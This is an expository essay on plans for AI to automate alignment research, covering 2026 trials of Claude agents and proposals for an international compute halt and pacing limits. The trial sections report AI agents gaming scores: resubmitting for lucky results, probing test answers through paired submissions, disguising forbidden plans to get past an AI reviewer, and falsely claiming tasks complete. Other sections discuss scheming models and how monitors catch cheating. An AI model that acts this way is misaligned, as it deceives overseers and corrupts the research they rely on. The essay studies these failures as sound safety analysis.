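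That would be a useful test, though it covers only questions that people have answered. Clymer accepts that the training fails if the AI pretends to look for the truth. A commenter also reported that when language models help with mathematics or unusual algorithms, finding their subtle mistakes seems to take longer than doing the work from scratch, which would make evaluation no easier than generation for such work.

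Carlsmith sees three ways forward on sabotage. The first capable AI researchers may not be schemers, partly because an AI can do a bounded research task without having any long-term goal. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If some are schemers, researchers may learn to detect and prevent scheming. As a temporary last resort, developers could use possible schemers for work that people can check very strictly, while blocking any chance for the AIs to escape or manipulate anyone. He says this last option "should scare us", and that developers who seem headed for it should first look for a different plan.

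Carlsmith expects any AI able to take over could also do alignment research as well as the best people. Such an AI would probably eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. This suggests the usefulness threshold is no higher than the danger threshold, but the two could still be very close.

He agrees with part of Yudkowsky's worry about alignment as a research subject. It makes an AI think about human psychology and computer security, which narrower sciences mostly avoid. But companies already train their models on internet text full of both, so he thinks the additional risk is worth taking.

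### Errors that nobody intended

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that undetected errors in fuzzy tasks could convince people that a misaligned AI is safe. They set aside sabotage and the case in which researchers know they have failed to find a solution.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People reliably recognize a bus in a picture, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Alignment research includes much harder judgements, such as what an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Developers can't settle this by putting the stronger AI in a position to do serious harm and watching what it does. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity. In alignment, developers might discover a similar mistake only after deploying a dangerous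 AI.

Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an AI tends to make 100 kinds of error, and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' approval removes those 90 and leaves the ten they miss, so the AI's work now looks perfect to them. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

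Bowkis and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how correct research can still lead to overconfidence. Ten papers each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

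Current models already produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely stated that it had finished the task in 29% of samples. Ordinary tasks would presumably give lower rates, because an honest solution is available. These failures are also fairly easy to catch in code. But an AI doing alignment research may well be given a problem it can't solve, and a false report of success would be much harder to recognize.

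Scalable oversight could help by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these will still be fuzzy, and that existing methods for recombining them don't handle shared errors well. They suggest testing new methods on questions that only experts can answer unaided, to see whether non-experts reach the right answer with AI help. Automated alignment research could still succeed despite these problems, but making the AI honest would not be enough.

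### Time and investment

Carlsmith's practical worries are that AI will learn to speed up AI development long before it can do much for safety, that too little time will then remain, and that companies won't invest enough. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. He considers these problems extremely serious and says he has no "especially fancy" answer to them. He thinks people have to put in the money and effort, and slow AI development enough to make time for the work.

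AI could speed up alignment research and still cause it to finish too late, if it speeds up AI development more. Suppose that, at the old pace, alignment needs five more years of work and dangerous AI is six years away. Alignment researchers would finish a year early. If AI makes development ten times as fast and alignment research only three times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in about seven months, but the alignment work takes 20 months. The world is then worse off than if AI had sped up neither.

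People disagree about how much time AI will have to help with alignment. The philosopher Will MacAskill expects a period in which "vast quantities of AI labour" could help align the next generation of models. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* disputes this. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that there will be no gap between the first expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents where mistakes have very serious consequences, because many companies are developing and deploying AI at once and its abilities grow unevenly.

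AI might save some time without being a complete researcher. In the discussion under Clymer's essay, one commenter estimated that cheap, fast AI could speed up safety work five to ten times if it could do week-long programming and training tasks, even without interesting ideas of its own. Another objected that such tasks would have to make up most of the work. By the speed-up formula, a tenfold gain requires AI to do 90% of the work. If the hardest part is understanding what intelligence and agency are, the gain could be much smaller.

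### Leike's case in 2026

By early 2026 Leike had grown more confident, and he argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous in 2025, when heavy use of reinforcement learning produced models that cheated and deceived people. Anthropic then used AI agents to try to provoke bad behaviour in its models, for example by threatening them with shutdown, while another AI judged the results. By this measure, the models released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May. Fairly simple changes to training had reduced one group of harmful behaviours in agents to almost zero.

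He also thought the automated researcher was close, because Claude was writing nearly all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. Developers only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could still read and understand its work, since it would be in their own field.

The audits are evidence that developers can correct bad behaviour they know how to look for. But Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and the 45% cheating rate comes from a later Claude model. An AI can learn not to blackmail anyone and still cheat when it can't finish its work.

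Leike admits that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He suggests working around the problem. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, such as how well a weak model can supervise a strong one. An AI with poor judgement about which ideas are worth trying could try many of them, pick out the most interesting results and repeat those experiments several times.

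Repeating an experiment catches lucky results, but not a wrong assumption behind all the experiments. A reader of the essay added that researchers use judgement throughout their work, including when they choose which results to plot and which patterns to mention. People can't check all of these judgements separately, and closely related models may make the same mistakes. Leike's workarounds seem likely to speed up a lot of useful research. They help less with the final decision on whether a stronger AI is safe, the decision Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

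### Whether alignment has to come first

Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, say the plan makes an "ordering error" because people need aligned AI before they can safely get much help from it. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI no smarter than people couldn't solve alignment, and that people couldn't trust one smart enough to do so. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, their online supplement, adds that an AI may seem friendly in situations like those in its training but stop being friendly once it has new options.

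Carlsmith answers that an automated researcher can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since the superintelligence could do the research too. So if people can eventually build an aligned superintelligence, they can also build an automated researcher, and probably sooner. This is right, but the plan saves work only if the researcher is much easier to align than the superintelligence.

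*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that developers would need to trust the first AI only with research tasks much like those in its training, whereas a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could have tested safely. Commenters replied that this assumes what the plan has to show. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Another recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. This commenter expected the same to happen with arguments for alignment plans.

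The other half of the objection, that human-level AI isn't smart enough, is close to the strong form of the pessimistic answer. If people could not solve alignment even with much more time, then 10,000 copies of a human-level researcher would probably fail too, unless speed and numbers let them find something that people never would. Carlsmith grants that alignment may be this hard, but he thinks automated research would still be useful because it could produce evidence of the difficulty and help persuade developers to stop.

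## 2026: Trials of automated alignment research

When Leike wrote that the problem looked solvable, the evidence that AI could do alignment research was mostly indirect. In April and August 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two large trials in which AI agents did some of this research with little human help. Both trials gave the agents a score to improve. Other groups tried similar agents on questions without a reliable score and got much worse results.

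### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April trial, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike), studied a problem that Leike's team had worked on at OpenAI. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a weaker model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The aim is for the student to learn the task without learning the teacher's mistakes. In this trial, the teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

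The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student does after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and is right 75% of the time has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent proposed ideas and ran experiments in its own isolated workspace. It sent its student's predictions to a server for scoring and shared its findings with the other agents on a forum. One method they found scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples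 where the teacher's answers best fitted patterns inside the student, for instance where similar examples had the same answer.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the trial, reports that giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Giving them a fixed sequence of steps made them perform worse, because they could no longer try an idea in a small test before committing to a long experiment.

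The 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test. Results on other tasks are better evidence. For these, the researchers adjusted the best method's settings but not its design. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging answers to mathematics problems. On judging code, it recovered 0.47, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

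The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's commercial models. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they applied the method, since they tried only a simple version. They also warn that the agents tend to propose ideas that exploit features specific to the models and data they worked with.

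### High scores without the intended work

The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which of those groups were usually correct.
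- Agents trained many copies of a student with different random settings and kept the luckiest one.
- To learn the answer to a test question, agents submitted both possible answers and compared the scores.

The last trick resembles the commenter's idea for Arbital's theorem-proving oracle, in which many yes-or-no answers add up to a complete design. In the trick, each pair of submissions reveals one bit. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very low, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

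None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Because the mathematics and coding tasks were so easy to game, the researchers used them only to check whether methods from the chat task transferred.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on work closer to what safety teams at AI companies do. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce one type of bad behaviour in a small, freely available model. The agents could change the training method and the data, or edit the model's internal workings. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from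 a stronger model or use any test data. Another AI read the code for every method before it ran.

Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. The *safety headroom* on a benchmark is the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares of headroom they closed. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is about 43%. If it closes none on one of them, the mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

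The table gives the best results, as they appear in another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
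| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 40% |
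| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, so the improvements did not come just from learning the tests. The methods still worked when the researchers applied them to larger models. For deception, the larger model was 4.5 times the size of the one the agents had used, and for the other failures it was 1.8 to 4.7 times the size.

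An AI auditor then invented new situations and tried to provoke each failure in conversations of one, three or five turns. An AI judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation. The treated models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. This is good evidence, because nobody had used the audit to choose the methods. Variety in the original benchmarks mattered, since methods that agents had developed against only one benchmark did not carry over to others.

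The score did not count harm to the model's other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their check could detect only large losses. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but if the changes were independent and due to chance, all ten would be drops only about one time in 1,000, so at least some of the harm is probably real. A search for safer behaviour is not rewarded for preserving an ability beyond what the check requires.

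A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), a lower rate than in April, either because the agents cheated less or because the safeguards worked better. This count excludes any cheating the monitor didn't recognize. In most of the detected cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents imitated the format of a benchmark, and others disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would approve it. One resubmission ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, but none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

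### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. These people had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a better idea than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents closed 67% of the headroom, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On sycophancy, the agents closed 26%, compared with 12% for the best human idea.

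The contest was unequal because the people proposed an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from the results. If each attempt is equally likely to be the best, choosing the best of 150 supplies about seven bits of optimization. Choosing the highest score also favours lucky results. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the top method would look about eight points better than it was. That could explain much of the difference on sycophancy, but not the difference on jailbreaks.

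Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, but the total costs were closer. If each used the maximum time, one human idea cost $1,200 and a team of five agents cost $960, plus the cost of computing for its experiments. For similar money, the agents supplied a long list of methods with test results, compared with one untested proposal from a person.

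Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to how well they did. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method used the same basic approach of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. The people may therefore have had good ideas and lacked only the chance to improve them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

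### A model that trained a stronger one

One part of the August trial comes close to the first link in a chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could change the model only by writing training data. It had to reduce all ten failures together without making any of them significantly worse. The researchers also rejected data that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests.

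Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. Sonnet chose its solution based on scores from the same type of audit that produced the 65%, whereas Anthropic's full training had to serve many other purposes. The early version of Opus had also already received some alignment-related training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make models into capable agents.

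The plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* depends on an estimate of scheming, which the audit also can't provide. The audit can find a model that lies when pressed, but a schemer might behave well throughout.

### Research without a reliable score

Researchers at Arcadia Impact, which has an alignment research team, studied three of their own runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run used four to six Claude agents and produced many submissions. The first task was to teach a model sets of related facts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But when the team paused individual agents and asked about their work, it found that one had abandoned its own research to copy a competing agent. Another had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to exploit random variation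 in the score.

In the second run, agents tried to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive later training. They reached the top score almost immediately, then devised harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. This was the most successful of the three runs, and the agents did much the same when the team repeated the run.

The third task had no clear measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence and write an article arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading to the AI safety researchers who use it, and a language model graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions the article had barely changed, because the agents had decided that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher one. When the team told them to do good science instead, they kept following their original instruction to maximize the score.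 One agent began collecting real data after a restart, but returned to chasing the score when it lost first place. The team notes that asking for evidence on only one side may have encouraged bad behaviour.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a score. They gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who wrote the papers to review the results. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data falls outside what a model for analysing tables can handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for experiments.

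The agents did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Their first hypotheses resembled the original researchers' hypotheses. But both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of two and one out of six. The agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as important negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

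The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and these reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later pointed out. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, so part of the problem was that they didn't act on good criticism. But the reviews don't show that AI can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been just as accurate.

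Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all of the same problems. They found no significant cheating in any of this work, which suggests that agents are less inclined to cheat when they have no score to raise. Cheating may also have been harder because a human expert read the result.

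### Search from the agents, targets from people

In the two Anthropic trials, people had already turned a goal, such as "supervise a stronger AI" or "make the model honest", into a score, which was itself hard. The AI agents then had to find a training method that raised the score, and a program or another AI could check each attempt within hours. The agents' hardest step was finding a method that still worked on new data and models.

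Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, which were ordinary commercial models, are therefore at or above the usefulness threshold for this kind of alignment work. This supports Christiano's expectation that AI could do valuable research before it understood the subject better than people do, and is evidence against a broad version of the claim that AI must be superhuman to help with alignment. It doesn't show that these models are above the usefulness threshold for the whole plan, which also needs the work that people did in these trials.

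Choosing what to measure is part of that work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas, and that current agents aren't good enough at finding where someone has gamed a score. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and groups it with conceptual work, which is harder to automate. Arcadia's second run is a small counterexample, since its agents designed better tests without being asked, though they began from a goal that people had stated clearly.

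A method that works in these trials may not carry over to much stronger systems. Calculating the weak-to-strong score requires knowing the correct answers. Wen and colleagues knew them, and for 800 hours the agents used feedback based on them to decide which methods to keep. If the student were far better than people at its task, nobody could calculate the ceiling, and the agents would have no score to guide them. Developers would have to trust a method because it had worked on weaker models. The August tests are encouraging for models four or five times larger, but none of those models could have escaped control or knowingly deceived its testers over a long period.

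Testing will also become slower. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time. With half an hour of training per attempt, five agents can get through 150 methods in a weekend. If each test took three days and each agent ran one test at a time, the same 150 would take 90 days. Anthropic suggests, as Leike did, that trying many ideas can make up for poor judgement. This is plausible when attempts are quick, but much less so when a team has time for only a few.

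The trials produced little that resembles new theory. In August, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used one approach from the existing literature, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family. When Chen and colleagues made the agents favour unusual ideas, the resulting model behaved much better in the audit for power seeking and worse in the one for sycophancy. People might not have thought of some of the April methods, but these were still ways to improve the results of a particular student and teacher. If aligning superintelligence requires a new understanding of what goals are and how training creates them, as MIRI believes, these results are little evidence of whether AI can supply it.

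### How safe the agents were

The agents were probably passively safe in these settings, though nobody tested this directly. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.8 to the public. Most of the models the agents trained were too small to do much damage, and other software checked the agents' work. The agents broke rules to get higher scores, but Chen and colleagues don't think they were trying hard to avoid detection.

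Part of this safety came from the jobs the agents had. A misaligned agent that trains a two-billion-parameter model for an experiment can ruin the experiment, but if it prepares training data for a company's next major model, it could pass its own aims on to a stronger model. This risk was small in the Sonnet trial because the best solution consisted of a few thousand examples from simple templates and public data, which people could read through. Larger datasets would be harder to check. As developers give agents more authority over real training, they lower the danger threshold, even if the agents don't become more capable.

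## From 2023: Halting or capping AI development

A halt to AI development requires almost nothing from AI. Governments would stop anyone from building more capable systems, and people could then work on alignment without a competitor about to overtake them. Diplomats, inspectors and intelligence agencies would do the work that MIRI once meant to give to a minimal AI.

### Why MIRI turned to a halt

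By December 2020, the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", in Soares's words, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans. MIRI said in an early 2024 strategy update that its main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

MIRI had thought an international halt so hard to achieve that a solution using aligned AI looked more promising. It then lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 most of its researchers predicted AGI within ten years. MIRI also became more hopeful about persuading people. Politicians and the public reacted to warnings about extinction more reasonably than it had expected, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing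 the risk should be a global priority.

MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Its second choice was an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decide to. One staff member disagreed with the change, arguing in a footnote that MIRI was better placed to do research and that AI companies would be easier to influence than regulators over the next one to three years.

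### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's governance team later wrote a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of computing operations that anyone may use to train an AI:

- Above 10^24 operations, the coalition bans training.
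- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the training.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely available models from 2025, took roughly four and five times the banned amount of compute, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

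To enforce the limits, the coalition would first find existing AI chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and spies. It would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running old models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of these checks.

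The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If a project still came close to superintelligence, coalition members could take stronger measures to disrupt it.

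The halt might last decades. Conditions for ending it could include a research field with a several-year record of solving alignment problems, and broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it at once, though they saw no political will for that. They also wanted the halt to begin before anyone trained a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. An AI that can do AI research makes control even harder, because it could find methods that need fewer chips. A year later, it was already harder to begin a halt before that point. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* described AI progress as drastically fast since about that summer.

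### Keeping tools and giving up autonomy

Two other plans would stop only some kinds of AI. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment, and would require licenses for other powerful systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes stopping only systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once. AlphaFold would be allowed because it does one job and doesn't act on its own, and so would a self-driving car, which acts on its own but only drives.

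Aguirre hopes these tools can provide much of what people want from more dangerous AI. Carlsmith, in a later essay in his series, expects people to give up more than such plans imply. For example, a strict version of Aguirre's rule would probably ban the Claude agents in the 2026 alignment trials, so people would have to plan the research and run the tools themselves.

The hardest step may be enforcing the line between a tool and an agent, since ordinary software can turn a question-answering model into an agent. Aguirre's answer relies partly on chips that could report their location, connect only to approved machines, and limit how much and how fast they compute. These controls restrict a system's size more easily than its autonomy, so governments would still need to inspect what companies do with the chips.

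### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan that doesn't require a signed agreement between rivals. If one country seems about to gain a decisive lead in AI, others sabotage its project, with anything from a cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. Each country knows this and therefore holds back. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

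*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the fear that would drive such attacks. Once AI can do AI research, a small lead may grow until the leading country can disable everyone else's defences, including their nuclear weapons, with little loss to itself. A rival that expects this has a strong reason to act early.

Carlsmith likes that this restraint could arise from existing rivalries, without a central authority. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if a country learns to protect its projects from sabotage. Countries would also have to roughly agree on how much progress is too much. If one country attacks a project that its owner considers harmless, it could start a war.

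The table compares what each plan needs.

| Plan | From AI | From hardware | From states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Nothing new | Nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities | A US–China coalition that inspects chips, restricts research and stops violators |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | Useful tools without broad autonomy | Records and limits of computing use | Laws and treaties that separate tools from more dangerous systems |
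| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Little, perhaps help with cyberattacks | Data centres that rivals can find and damage | Good intelligence and a credible threat of sabotage |

None of these proposals requires an AI to find a plan that people couldn't. They avoid the pessimistic answer in that sense, but they would all work only if dangerous AI requires a lot of hardware.

### How a compute cap erodes

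Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that restraint only delays the danger unless hardware and software both stop improving, and a cap on computing leaves the software free to improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

operations needed = operations needed today / *g*^*t*

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year. A newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), is about six. The table applies both rates to a system that needs 10^26 operations today. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take at the faster rate, if the system could run on so few chips.

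| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold gain | Operations needed, sixfold gain | Time on 16 H100s, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | about 400 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 66 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 11 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 22 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 16 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 19 days |

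At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to train the system falls below the threshold of MIRI's ban after about two and a half years. After four years, someone could train it in a few months on a set of chips exempt from inspection. To keep the same systems out of reach for three years, the coalition would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level where monitoring now begins.

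Starting from 10^26 may, if anything, overstate how effective a cap would be. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would not have stopped those models. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

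Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. Companies can get more from a trained model by letting it reason for longer. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this undermines laws that assume larger training runs are the main route to more capable AI.

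That is why MIRI's draft includes a ban on research, although Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea". If the ban worked, the gains in the table would slow or stop. They would probably slow somewhat even without a ban, because researchers need a lot of computing for their experiments and would have less of it. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre by its power use and have no comparable way to find a small group of people with a better algorithm. Carlsmith compares this problem to the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which continued for years in many facilities after the country signed a treaty banning it.

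Carlsmith calculates how long a hidden project would take to catch up, using an estimate that the computing needed halves every eight months. If the leading developers stop, a project with 10% of their computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. At the sixfold rate, the same projects would take about 15 and 31 months. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years if it tightened its limits over time, but he is much more doubtful that it could do so for decades.

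Erosion also weakens deterrence, because a country can threaten a data centre that covers several square kilometres but not a hundred small ones it can't find.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026 the leading companies began to propose limits of their own. In a September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace so that safety work could keep up, although progress would "still seem fast". In November, he said Anthropic wanted to use its pretraining delay of at least six weeks to improve the next model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

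The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. After Anthropic's earlier changes of pace, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

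Amodei also wants a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead from the start of self-improvement to extremely powerful AI, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. That might be enough to test each model for known problems, but it is very little time to discover a new theory of alignment.

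OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, offers a way to measure how close a model is to a limit. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the *loss*:

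loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text)

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code was about 0.99. When the loss had fallen to about 0.76, the models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Between those two points, the probability that the models typically assigned to the correct next piece of code rose from 37% to 47%.

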